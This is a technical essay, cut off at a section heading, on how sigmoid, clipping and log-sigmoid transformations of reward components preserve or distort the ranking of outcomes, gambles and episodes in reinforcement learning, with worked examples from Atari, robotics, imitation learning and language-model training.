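# Squashing Reward Components: When a Sigmoid Keeps the Intended Ordering of Outcomes and When It Creates New Incentives

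## Rewards, squashing functions and the ordering they should express

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns from scores for its own behaviour, with no examples of correct behaviour to copy. The score for a single step is called a reward. Training adjusts a policy, which is a rule that gives every possible action a probability in every situation. For a robot, the situation might be the position of each joint and the action a torque on each motor. For language models, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt plus the text so far as the situation and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action, so the policy is the language model itself.

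An episode is one complete run: a game, a drive, a finished answer. Its return is the sum of its rewards,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and, if it is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The same policy can produce different episodes on different runs, so training aims at the expected return, which is the average of G over all the episodes the policy might produce, each weighted by its probability. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write this quantity as J(π) for a policy π and note that J places all policies in an order. Training is a search for policies near the top of it. For language models much of this machinery collapses: the reward is typically zero at every token but the last, when one score arrives for the whole answer, and γ is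 commonly 1. The return is then just that one score.

The score often has several parts. An answer can be helpful but dangerous, so designers score each property they care about separately. These separate scores are the reward components, and they describe an outcome, which may be a final state, a written answer or a whole episode. Training needs a single number, so the components must be combined, and Yang and colleagues find that current practice with language models is typically to use a fixed weighted sum. The designer also has an intended ordering, which ranks outcomes and gambles over them. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, calls a reward function perfectly aligned when the ordering it creates matches that of the people with a stake in the result. Squashing a component changes the numbers being combined, so it can also change the ordering that the reward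 function creates.

### The sigmoid and its relatives

A squashing function is an increasing function that maps any score into a bounded range. The best known is the sigmoid,

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

which turns every real number into a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes about 0.88 and a score of 5 about 0.993. Negative scores mirror positive ones, since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x).

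The sigmoid's slope is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). The two factors add up to 1, so their product is largest when both are ½. The slope therefore peaks at ¼ when x = 0, and it falls to about 0.0066 at x = 5. Raising a score from 0 to 1 increases the reward by 0.23, while raising it from 5 to 6 increases it by only 0.004. The sigmoid is saturated in that second region, meaning that changes in the score barely affect the reward.

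The point at which the reward saturates depends on the units of the raw score, which are often arbitrary. Multiplying the score by a constant k before squashing makes the curve k times as steep at its middle. Subtracting a reference score (centring) moves the steepest part of the curve to that score, so the designer can choose where the reward is most sensitive.

| Function | Formula | Range | Slope at 0 | Far from 0 |
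|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−x)) | 0 to 1 | 1/4 | flattens at both ends |
| tanh | 2σ(2x) − 1 | −1 to 1 | 1 | flattens at both ends |
| Clipping to [−1, 1] | min(1, max(−1, x)) | −1 to 1 | 1 | exactly flat beyond ±1 |
| Log-sigmoid | −log(1 + e^(−x)) | below 0, with no lower limit | 1/2 | slope near 1 for low scores, near 0 for high ones |

Tanh is a sigmoid with its steepness doubled, then stretched and shifted, as in the table's formula. The practical difference is that tanh gives negative scores negative values.

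Unlike both of these, clipping creates ties. Scores of 2 and 1,600 both become 1, and the difference can't be recovered later. In exact arithmetic, the sigmoid always maps different scores to different values, but in 32-bit arithmetic the standard formula returns exactly 1 for any score above about 17.

The log-sigmoid is bounded above but not below. Its slope is 1 − σ(x), so a very bad score passes through almost unchanged (−10 stays at about −10), while a very good one ends up just under 0. The sigmoid, by contrast, maps −10 and −20 to almost the same value. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, subtract a reference value from the score before applying the log-sigmoid, and describe the result as linear below the reference and rapidly diminishing above it.

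### Why designers squash

The oldest reason for squashing rewards is that their scales differ, and Atari games are an extreme example. Maximum scores on the 57 games in a common benchmark range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in VideoPinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). In many algorithms, the size of a training update grows in proportion to the returns, so a learning rate that suits one game can fail on another, according to *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Updates can also grow faster than the returns. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues worked out that doubling the target values in a network with a squared-error loss quadruples the updates to the lower layers.

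*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) dealt with this by setting every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, so that one learning rate could be used for all seven games in the study. The paper acknowledges that the agent can then no longer tell a large reward from a small one. In Ms. Pac-Man, a single ghost can be worth 1,600 points, but it is worth 1 after clipping. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that an agent trained this way learns to collect rewards often, whatever their size, and sometimes behaves in a qualitatively different way as a result. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) names Bowling and Skiing as games that clipping makes impossible to solve, but adds that overall results tend to be good because many Atari games happen to suit an agent that gathers as many rewards as it can. A designer with a different task has no reason to count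 on this.

Unequal scales also cause trouble inside a single reward, because when components are added together, the one that varies most has the most influence on the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show this for GRPO, a training method that compares several answers to the same prompt. They simulated two components with standard deviations of 1 and 5. If the two are independent, the paper's formula gives a correlation with the training signal of about 0.98 for the wide component and 0.20 for the narrow one. *CorrGRPO* (2026) traces the same dominance to the variance of the sum, where components with large scales of variation make up most of both the variance and the covariance terms. *Two is better than one* (2026) combined a voting score between 0 and 1 with a certainty score on a larger scale, and the certainty score outweighed the voting score in the gradient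 by roughly a factor of ten.

A translation experiment by Ichihara and colleagues shows this effect on behaviour most clearly. They trained a small Llama model to turn English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward component for readability and another for accuracy. Average readability on the test set rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and the model eventually stopped writing Japanese characters. Both reported scores lie between 0 and 1, so squashing the components into that range would not by itself have prevented the failure. A component's influence depends on how much it varies among the outcomes being compared, and a squashed component deep in saturation hardly varies.

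Outlier rewards are a related worry. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict the return, and update the policy using the difference between the predicted and actual return. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao et al., 2025) suggests that very large rewards make the return too variable for the critic to learn, which makes the policy updates erratic and too aggressive. The paper proves that if every reward is between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ = 0.9. When γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, the formula gives no limit, but if the only reward is a final one between 0 and 1, its variance is still at most ¼.

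Some designers squash reward components because the rule that combines them, such as multiplication, requires it. Raw scores of −3 and −2 have a product of 6, while two scores of 2 have a product of 4, so a policy could gain by doing badly on both components. Keeping components between 0 and 1 prevents this. *dm_control* (2020), a library of simulated control tasks, supplies a function that returns 1 when a quantity lies within its target interval. If the designer sets a margin, the value falls smoothly as the quantity moves away from the interval. Averages and products of such terms also stay between 0 and 1. *Meta-World* (2019), a set of robot-arm tasks, uses a similar function with a long tail and combines the results with the Hamacher product.

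A more recent example comes from nuclear fusion. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a controller that holds a plasma in shape inside a tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber. Its reward has three components, based on the errors in the plasma's boundary, its magnetic centre and a point near the edge called the X-point. Each error passes through one half of a sigmoid, so that a perfect match scores 1 and an error of 8 cm scores 0.1. The reward then combines the three scores, giving most weight to the lowest. The designers used the sigmoid both to limit the effect of large errors and to specify how bad an 8 cm error is.

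### Two meanings of reward shaping

Writers use the term "reward shaping" for two different operations. Fu and colleagues use it for transforming an existing score. The reward model rates an answer, and the designer passes the rating through a sigmoid or a clip before training. Knox uses it for adding a further reward to the true one to hint at good behaviour. For example, a driving reward might include a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane, even though the passengers only care about arriving safely. Yang and colleagues define shaping as something that "modifies or augments the base reward", which covers both operations.

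Transforming a reward and adding a term to it can go wrong in different ways. A transformation uses only the information in the original scores, but it can distort the distances between them. An added term can introduce a consideration that has no place in the intended ordering, and a policy may then pursue it for its own sake. Guarantees for one operation also do not carry over to the other. The best-known guarantee, for potential-based shaping, covers added terms of one particular form and does not apply to a sigmoid applied to a score.

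### What there is to order

"Squashing preserves the ordering" can be true or false of the same reward, depending on what the speaker is ordering.

In the simplest case, where there is only one score, a sigmoid preserves the ordering of the score's values. If 5 is better than 3, then σ(5) is better than σ(3), and the same holds for any strictly increasing function.

Outcomes with several scores are harder to order, because one outcome can be safer but less helpful than another. Ranking the outcomes on each score separately doesn't determine which is better overall. That depends on how much helpfulness a given amount of safety is worth, and the rule for combining the scores sets this tradeoff whether or not the designer thought about it.

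For gambles, the distances between returns matter as well as their order. Knox gives the example of a vehicle whose return is 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These returns put the three outcomes in the right order. But a policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes once in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which ranks it above staying parked, and few people would agree with that ranking. Changing the crash return to −100 lowers the policy's expected return to −1 without changing the order of the three outcomes. Skalse and colleagues draw on a classical result that only positive affine transformations of the return (multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant) preserve preferences over gambles, and the sigmoid is not affine.

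Rewards add up over an episode, so a sensible order of single steps does not guarantee a sensible order of totals. In another of Knox's examples, a car earns 1 for each stretch of progress, 0 for idling and −1 for a crash. That order looks sensible step by step, but four stretches of progress followed by a crash total 3, while a car that never leaves its parking space gets 0. This fault is common. Of nine published reward functions for autonomous driving that allowed the comparison, seven gave a higher return to a drive that crashed halfway than to staying put. Rewards that arrive at every step therefore need a separate check on whole episodes, whereas for a language model with one score at the end, the episode and the outcome are the same thing.

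### Four answers

We can compare transformations using a small example. A language model can give four answers to a prompt, and each answer has a safety score and a helpfulness score. Zero means acceptable, positive scores mean better than acceptable, and negative scores mean worse.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Raw sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| C | −4 | 1 | −3 |
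| D | −6 | 2 | −4 |

The designer intends A over B over C over D. Any sensible rule will rank A and B above C and D, because both are at least as helpful as C and D and strictly safer. The only trade-offs are between A and B and between C and D. The designer prefers A's comfortable margin of safety to B's exceptional helpfulness, since B is barely safe enough. C and D are both unsafe, and the designer does not want D's slightly greater helpfulness to excuse its greater danger.

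Adding the raw scores orders C and D correctly but wrongly puts B, with 5, above A, with 4, because B's three extra points of helpfulness outweigh its two fewer points of safety. Wang and colleagues also object to raw sums because strength on one property can make up for weakness on another. In their example, one answer has a 0.9 probability of beating a reference answer on each of two properties, while a second answer has a probability of 0.45 on the first property and 0.99 on the second. The scores, which are the log-odds of these probabilities, add up to about 4.4 for both answers. The sum therefore doesn't distinguish an answer that is good on both properties from one that loses on the first more often than it wins. Leaving the scores untransformed is still a choice of trade-off.

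## Squashing a single reward: effects on outcomes, gambles and episodes

With only one reward component, there are no trade-offs between components to get wrong, and applying an increasing function such as the sigmoid is nearly harmless when outcomes are certain. Problems arise when a policy produces different outcomes on different runs, and they grow when training adds up rewards from many steps.

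### Certain outcomes and rounding

The sigmoid never reverses the ranking of two guaranteed outcomes, but rounding can make them tie. The sigmoid maps all high scores to values just below 1, and computers store too few digits to distinguish some of those values.

In float32, the usual 32-bit number format, the limit of about 17 comes from the gap between 1 and the next larger number, which is 2⁻²³. The sigmoid's denominator, 1 + e^(−x), rounds to exactly 1 once e^(−x) falls to half that gap, at x = 24 ln 2, or about 16.6. Few raw scores are that high, but language-model training often uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 8 bits of precision. In bfloat16, the same calculation returns 1 once x reaches 8 ln 2, or about 5.5. If the program computes the sigmoid in float32 and only stores the result in bfloat16, the limit is about 6.2.

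Different scores start rounding to the same value well before that point. Just below 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/256 apart, so every score between about 4.6 and 5.1 becomes 254/256. All scores of 4 or more share just six values. If a reward model scores most good answers between 6.5 and 9, they all get the same squashed reward, and a policy earns nothing extra for improving on any of them.

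The sigmoid preserves differences between low scores better, because floating-point numbers lie much closer together near 0. Float32 easily distinguishes σ(−20) from σ(−30). However, many training algorithms then subtract a baseline from the reward, which can erase the difference. If the baseline is 0.5, both results round to exactly −0.5. The simplest precautions are to keep rewards in float32 and to centre the scores so that the important differences fall on the steep part of the curve. The log-sigmoid preserves differences between high scores better than the sigmoid does, because its values there approach 0 instead of 1, provided the program computes log(1 + y) accurately for tiny y.

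The ties that clipping creates can change which policies are optimal. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen et al., 2018) illustrates this with a single-throw version of the Atari game Bowling, where the raw reward is the number of pins knocked down. If the reward is clipped to a maximum of 1, a policy that always knocks down one pin earns the same reward as one that always knocks down ten.

Even without rounding or clipping, the guarantee for outcomes that are certain doesn't cover the choice between two versions of a language model, because each version is a gamble over possible answers. The sigmoid doesn't change which single answer to a prompt is best, but one network has to answer many prompts, and training may improve some answers at the expense of others. Suppose one version of a model scores 0 and 8 on two equally common prompts, while another scores 3 on both. The raw averages are 4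 and 3, so the first version is better. After the sigmoid, the averages are about 0.75 and 0.95, so the second version ranks higher.

### Why gambles require a straight line

A sure score of 4 and an even chance of 0 or 8 have the same expected score, so the raw reward ranks them equally. A transformation f keeps them equal only if f(4) lies halfway between f(0) and f(8).

The same argument works for any three scores. Take a score b between a lower score a and a higher score c. There is always a gamble between a and c whose expected score is b: it gives c with probability p = (b − a)/(c − a) and a otherwise. To keep the tie between this gamble and a sure b, the transformation must satisfy

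f(b) = (1 − p)f(a) + p f(c).

As b moves from a to c, the right-hand side traces a straight line from f(a) to f(c), so f must follow that line. Since a and c can be as far apart as the scores allow, f must be a straight line over the whole range. Its slope must be positive, or higher scores would stop being better. Conversely, every line with positive slope preserves the rankings, because the expected value of mX + n is m times the expected value of X, plus n. This reasoning underlies the classical result on positive affine transformations, which Skalse and colleagues take from von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 work on expected utility.

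The sigmoid still passes this test in some tasks. If the raw reward can take only two values, such as pass or fail for a program, any increasing function is harmless, because a straight line runs through any two points. The sigmoid is also nearly straight close to its centre. At a score of 1 it gives 0.731, while its tangent at the centre gives 0.75. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, only gambles with similar expected scores are likely to change places.

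### The sigmoid's attitude to risk

Further from the centre, the effect is large. The table compares two pairs of options, and the options in each pair have the same expected raw score.

| Option | Expected raw score | Expected sigmoid | Expected log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sure −4 | −4 | 0.018 | −4.02 |
| Even chance of −8 or 0 | −4 | 0.250 | −4.35 |
| A sure 4 | 4 | 0.982 | −0.02 |
| Even chance of 0 or 8 | 4 | 0.750 | −0.35 |

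Below its centre the sigmoid gets steeper as scores rise. Moving up from −4 to 0 adds 0.48 to the reward, while moving down from −4 to −8 lowers it by less than 0.02. A policy can therefore get a higher expected reward from an even gamble between −8 and 0 than from a certain −4. The gamble is worth as much as a certain score of about −1.1, so it beats any certain score below that. Above the centre the curve flattens and favours certainty instead. An even gamble between 0 and 8 is worth only as much as a certain score of about 1.1.

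Economists measure this kind of attitude to risk by −f″(x)/f′(x), the negative of the function's curvature divided by its slope. The value is positive when the function favours certainty and negative when it favours gambles. For the sigmoid it is 2σ(x) − 1, which runs from −1 at very low scores, through 0 at the centre, to 1 at very high scores. If the designer first multiplies the scores by a constant k, the limits become −k and k, so a steeper sigmoid favours gambles more strongly at the bottom and certainty more strongly at the top. For the log-sigmoid the value is σ(x), which is never negative. At low scores it is close to 0, so the log-sigmoid treats gambles there almost as the raw score does.

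Squashing a safety score with a sigmoid can favor a gamble that has a worse average score. Among the four answers to a prompt, B has a safety score of 0, C has −4 and D has −6. If training uses safety alone, a policy that always gives C has an expected squashed reward of 0.018. A policy that gives D 96% of the time and B 4% of the time has 0.022, so it ranks higher, although its average raw score is −5.76, compared with −4 for always giving C. On the raw score, a mix of B and D would rank above always giving C only if it gave B more than a third of the time.

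Squashing also distorts the choice in Knox's driving example. The raw returns (10 for success, 0 for parking, −50 for a crash) rank driving above parking when the chance of a crash is below one in six. Lowering the crash return to −100 reduces that limit to one in eleven. If the designer then passes the return for the whole trip through a sigmoid, success becomes almost exactly 1, parking 0.5 and a crash almost exactly 0, so driving ranks above parking whenever the chance of a crash is below about one in two. The limit is the same whether the crash return is −50 or −100, so the sigmoid cancels the designer's correction. Dividing the original returns by 10 before squashing lowers the limit only to about 32%.

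A designer may want this pattern when an outcome only counts once it clears a threshold, because then all failures are about equally bad and exceeding the threshold by a wide margin adds little. A steep sigmoid centred at the threshold makes the expected reward roughly equal to the probability of clearing it. A football team that is losing in the last minute sends everyone forward for the same reason, since losing by two goals is hardly worse than losing by one. The flat top is also useful on its own when the designer wants a policy to be reliably good and not to risk ordinary quality for an occasional brilliant result.

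A sigmoid is a poor fit for harms that keep getting worse. The designer can then move its centre down to the lowest score that a policy is likely to reach. With the centre at −8, a sure −4 gets 0.982 and an even gamble between −8 and 0 gets 0.750, so the policy prefers the sure outcome. However, raw scores of 0 and 4 become 0.9997 and 0.999994, which leaves the policy almost no reason to improve at the high end. The log-sigmoid removes the incentive to gamble without moving the centre, but it has no lower bound.

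### Episodes that can end early

Squashing each reward before adding them up can change which episode has the higher return, even when nothing is random. Suppose a robot receives −1 at every step until it reaches a goal. Reaching the goal in 10 steps returns −10 and loitering for 100 steps returns −100, so the reward encourages speed. The sigmoid turns each −1 into 0.269. The 10-step episode then returns 2.69 and the 100-step episode returns 26.9, so the reward encourages loitering.

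The cause is the zero reward after an episode ends. Skalse and colleagues model the end as a terminal state that a policy can never leave and where every step gives a reward of 0. Under the raw reward, another step gives −1, which is worse than being finished. The sigmoid raises the −1 to 0.269 but leaves the zeros unchanged, because no program applies it to them, so another step becomes better than being finished.

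A designer could fix this by giving the robot σ(0) = 0.5 for each step after it finishes, until the episode reaches 100 steps. The fast episode would then total 2.69 + 90 × 0.5 = 47.7, above the 26.9 for loitering. Subtracting σ(0) from the squashed reward at every step is easier. A reward of zero then stays zero, each step before the robot finishes earns −0.231, and the totals are −2.31 for the fast episode and −23.1 for loitering, which is the right order.

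Subtracting σ(0) does not make the function safe for sums in general, however. Add the possibility of a crash that pays −200 and ends the episode immediately:

| Episode | Raw | Sigmoid | Sigmoid minus ½ | Scores divided by 100, then sigmoid minus ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in 10 steps | −10 | 2.69 | −2.31 | −0.025 |
| Loiter for 100 steps | −100 | 26.9 | −23.1 | −0.25 |
| Crash on the first step | −200 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.38 |

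The plain sigmoid ranks loitering first, and the shifted sigmoid ranks crashing first because no single event can subtract more than 0.5, which is less than the total penalty for three ordinary steps. Dividing the scores by 100 restores the intended ordering by keeping ordinary steps on the nearly straight part of the curve. A crash then carries the same penalty as about 150 ordinary steps. But any lower bound on the reward for a step limits how many ordinary steps a disaster can outweigh, and a designer should work out that number before training.

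The shifted sigmoid compresses large gains as well as large penalties. One reward of 6 is worth twice as much as three rewards of 1, but after the shifted sigmoid it is worth 0.50, while the three small ones total 0.69. Skalse and colleagues have a theorem that covers both problems, about which changes to a reward preserve the ranking of all possible fragments of an episode. Such a change must preserve the order of single-step rewards. It must also keep zero at zero, because otherwise the ranking of taking one step against taking none could change.

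These two conditions are necessary but not sufficient, as a small task in the same paper shows. The task has one state and two actions, which give rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the smaller reward twice returns 1 + γ, the same as taking the larger one once. Only multiplying both rewards by the same positive number preserves this tie. With γ = 0.9, the shifted sigmoid breaks it, giving returns of 0.44 for the two small rewards and 0.37 for the large one.

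These effects depend on episodes having different lengths or containing more than one reward. If every episode has the same number of steps, adding a constant to each reward adds the same amount to every return. The simulated control tasks in *dm_control* mostly work this way, so a policy can't prolong an episode to collect more of their positive rewards. Using such a reward in a task that ends when the robot succeeds would bring back the incentive to delay success. For a language model with a single score at the end, only the effect on gambles remains.

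Walking robots can have the opposite problem. A fall usually ends the episode, and early in training the penalties for effort and jerky movement can outweigh the reward for walking, so the best available policy is to fall over immediately. One remedy is to replace any negative total for a step with 0. Continuing is then never worse than ending the episode, so the robot can't increase its total reward by falling. However, all steps with negative totals become equally good, so the penalties no longer provide guidance on those steps. In a task with a finish line, the robot may also earn more reward by never crossing it.

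### Survival and termination in imitation learning

The clearest experimental evidence of how much a reward's sign matters comes from imitation learning. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a policy learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert, and the policy's reward rises with D. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the formula that converts D into a reward can determine whether the policy learns the task at all.

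The three formulas they discuss turn out to be closely related to the sigmoid. If the discriminator produces a raw score x and D = σ(x), then each formula is an increasing function of x:

| Reward | In terms of x | Sign | Likely effect when episodes can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | log(1 + e^x) | always positive | the policy prolongs the episode |
| log D | log σ(x), the log-sigmoid | always negative | the policy ends the episode quickly |
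| log D − log(1 − D) | x | either | depends on how well the policy imitates |

All three rank single steps in the same order, so the differences in behaviour come from where zero lies and how the values add up.

Kostrikov and colleagues apply the positive formula to a task with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An imitator can instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives the backward step a reward of almost 0, since the expert never takes it. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the imitator's, so D = 1/2 and the reward is 0.69. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the imitator's, so D = 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. With γ = 0.99, the return is 1.78 for the direct route and 2.44 for the detour, so the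 imitator does better by looping even though the discriminator correctly classifies the backward step as non-expert.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, consider an idealised discriminator that gives a fixed reward R for each step that matches the expert's and 0 for every other step. A policy can copy the expert until just before the goal and then alternate forever between a wrong step and a right one. They show that this is at least as good as finishing whenever the discount factor γ satisfies γ ≥ 1 − γ², or about γ ≥ 0.618. Values used in practice are much higher. At γ = 0.99, the endless loop is worth about 50 times as much as the final step to the goal.

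Positive rewards work well when the task is to survive. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it gets into a bad pose. Kostrikov and colleagues trained it with a discriminator that returned D = 0.5 at every step, so the reward was a constant 0.69. Without any demonstrations, the robot reached a score of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and did better than a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward has captured what the expert was doing.

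The same positive formula failed on tasks where speed mattered. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks in as few frames as possible, or push one block next to another. Given 600 human demonstrations, the arm completely failed to learn the experts' behaviour. It succeeded once Kostrikov and colleagues stopped assuming that the state after the end of an episode was worth 0. They gave the discriminator an extra input showing whether the episode had ended, and let it learn a reward for that state like any other. If experts finish quickly, the discriminator learns to associate the finished state with experts, so finishing earns a reward.

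Always-negative rewards push policies to end the episode, but not necessarily in the intended way. Jena and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. In the simplest ones, an episode ended only when the policy reached the goal. A policy with the negative formula learned the task there even when D was fixed at 0.5, only because finishing stopped the penalties. In others, an episode also ended when the policy opened the wrong door or touched lava, and the negative formula led to poor policies because a quick failure stops the penalties just as well as success does. The learned reward for the end state had a similar weakness, because it did not distinguish reaching the goal from other endings.

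Jena and colleagues recommend the formula whose reward can be positive or negative. With this formula, a wrong step in their idealised setting earns −R, so a policy that alternates between wrong and right steps gains nothing from the loop, and finishing is better for every γ. In the grid worlds with several possible endings, this reward did significantly better than the others. However, Jena and colleagues averaged only three training runs per experiment and compared the new reward with their own variant of the end-state method.

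Allowing both signs may not be enough, however. Jena and colleagues assume a discriminator that can already identify the expert's action in every state. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that early in training the discriminator can easily distinguish an untrained policy from the expert, so nearly all the policy's rewards are negative and it learns to end episodes early. Whether taking another step is better than stopping therefore depends on how far training has progressed. Centring a sigmoid on the current policy's average score is likely to cause a similar drift, because the score that maps to zero changes during training.

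### From clipping rewards to rescaling values

Clipping rewards in Atari games keeps zero at zero, so it doesn't create a bonus for prolonging the episode, but it can change which of two totals is larger. In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot is worth 10 points and a cherry 100 (*Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Clipping gives both the same reward, so two dots become worth more than one cherry.

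Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with Pop-Art, which rescales the network's prediction targets by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running measure of spread. Whenever those statistics change, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that every prediction stays the same in the original units. The transformation is affine, and the agent still maximises the sum of the original rewards. With an averaging rate of 10⁻⁴, the normalised targets stay between −100 and 100 whatever the rewards are. They report that Pop-Art made clipping unnecessary without lowering overall performance.

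Pohlen and colleagues use a curved function instead, but they apply it to predicted returns and leave the rewards alone. Their function is

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z.

The function maps zero to zero and grows roughly like a square root for moderate values. A return of 10 becomes 2.4, a return of 100 becomes 10.05 and a return of 10,000 becomes 199. The network stores these compressed values. To calculate a new training target, the algorithm takes the stored value of the next state, undoes the compression, discounts the result, adds the raw reward and compresses the total. It therefore adds rewards in their original units, so ten dots are worth exactly as much as one cherry if the agent collects them at the same time.

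Pohlen and colleagues prove that in a deterministic task this procedure converges to h of the true optimal values for any strictly increasing h. The best action in each state stays the same, because an increasing function preserves the order of guaranteed outcomes. For tasks with randomness, their result about the optimum covers only linear functions. In those tasks the algorithm averages compressed returns, so a guaranteed return of 100 has a stored value of 10.05, while an even chance of 0 or 220 has a stored value of 8.03, although its average return is 110. Applying the function to values therefore solves the problem of adding up rewards, but it can still rank a gamble below a guaranteed return that is smaller than the gamble's average.

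A sigmoid would be a bad choice for this procedure. Undoing the compression magnifies any error in the network's prediction, and flatter functions magnify it more. The last term of h, 0.01z, keeps the slope of h from falling below 0.01, so errors grow by a factor of at most 100. Undoing a sigmoid where its input was 10 would multiply small errors by about 22,000.

The resulting agent outperformed an average human player on 40 of 42 Atari games, using the same settings for every game. Pohlen and colleagues also gave it expert demonstrations and added a term to the training loss to keep its predictions stable, so we can't tell from the score how much of the gain came from rescaling. Still, the result shows that an agent can learn from unclipped rewards across games with very different reward scales.

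### Changes that leave the ranking of policies alone

Which changes to a reward are safe in every case depends on what the designer needs to preserve. Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes always preserve the rankings of fragments and gambles, and which always preserve the set of optimal policies. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives the corresponding result for the ranking of all policies.

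| What must stay the same | Changes that are always safe |
|---|---|
| Ranking of all fragments of episodes | Multiplying every reward by the same positive number |
| Ranking of all gambles over whole episodes | The same, plus potential-based shaping with equal potential at every starting state |
| Ranking of all policies | Multiplying by a positive number, any potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average |
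| Set of optimal policies | Any change that leaves the same actions best in every state |

Potential-based shaping adds a bonus that cancels over an episode. Moving reward between the results of an action keeps the action's average reward the same. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability and gives a reward of 2 in either case, the designer can give 3 in one state and 1 in the other. The average is still 2, so every policy has the same expected return. This would change the ranking of individual episodes, so it appears only lower in the table. In every row, the designer may also change the rewards for steps that can never happen.

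A sigmoid applied to each step's reward isn't on the list for any of the three rankings. It may still leave the optimal policies unchanged, but the formula alone is not enough to tell. Skalse and colleagues' test for optimal policies requires that each state have a value that the best actions under the old reward, and only those actions, achieve under the new one. These values depend on where each action leads and on the discount factor. The same sigmoid can therefore preserve the optimal policies in one environment and change them in another, so a designer who changes the environment has to check again.

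Preserving only the optimal policies is also risky, because training often stops at a policy that is good but not optimal. Skalse and colleagues suggest for this reason that it may be wise to preserve the whole ranking. In the robot example with a crash, a transformation might keep the fast route on top but rank crashing above a slow success. If the robot never found the fast route during training, it would then learn to crash.

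The example of the loitering robot depends on whether adding a constant to every reward can change how policies rank. If γ is below 1 and the task never ends, adding a constant c is a kind of potential-based shaping. It adds c/(1 − γ) to every return, which is 50 when c = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, so no policy gains on any other. Skalse and Abate therefore count constant shifts as harmless. Skalse and colleagues also require the potential to be 0 in terminal states, which rules out a constant shift in tasks that can end. With the same numbers, the constant adds 4.8 to the return of a 10-step episode and 31.7 to that of a 100-step episode. The more permissive result therefore justifies using a sigmoid without subtracting σ(0) only if a policy has no control over when its episodes end.

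## Adding several squashed scores: when the ordering survives

Squashing each of two scores before adding them can reverse the ranking of two guaranteed outcomes, which squashing a single score can't do. The ranking can reverse because squashing changes how large a gain on one score is needed to make up for a given loss on the other.

### The common-slope condition

Suppose a designer is happy with the ordering that the raw sum x + y creates, and wants to replace it with f(x) + g(y), where f and g are increasing functions. If x and y can each take any value in an interval, whatever the other one is, the new sum ranks all outcomes as the raw sum does only if

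f(x) = ax + b and g(y) = ay + c, with the same a > 0.

Both functions must be straight lines with the same slope, though their constants b and c can differ. The sigmoid isn't straight on any interval, so adding sigmoids always reverses some comparisons or breaks some ties.

The proof looks at trades between the two scores. Raising x by a small amount t and lowering y by t leaves the raw sum unchanged, so it must leave the new sum unchanged too. The rise in x adds about f′(x)t and the fall in y removes about g′(y)t, so

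f′(x) = g′(y)

at every pair of scores. Now hold y fixed and let x vary. The right-hand side stays the same, so f has the same slope everywhere. Call it a. Since g′(y) equals a for every y, g has that slope as well. Conversely, two lines with slope a give a(x + y) plus a constant, which ranks outcomes exactly as x + y does.

The result also holds for functions with corners or jumps. For a trade of any size t, f(x + t) − f(x) must equal g(y) − g(y − t), and the right side doesn't depend on x. So f rises by the same amount over every step of length t, and an increasing function with this property is a straight line. With more than two scores, the argument applies to each pair. If the raw sum has weights, as in 3x + y, the slopes must be in the same proportion as the weights.

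The ratio f′(x)/g′(y) is the local exchange rate between x and y. For small changes, it gives the number of units of y that make up for each unit of x lost. The raw sum has an exchange rate of 1 everywhere, and any sum that preserves its ordering must have the same rate.

### Which orderings a sum can express

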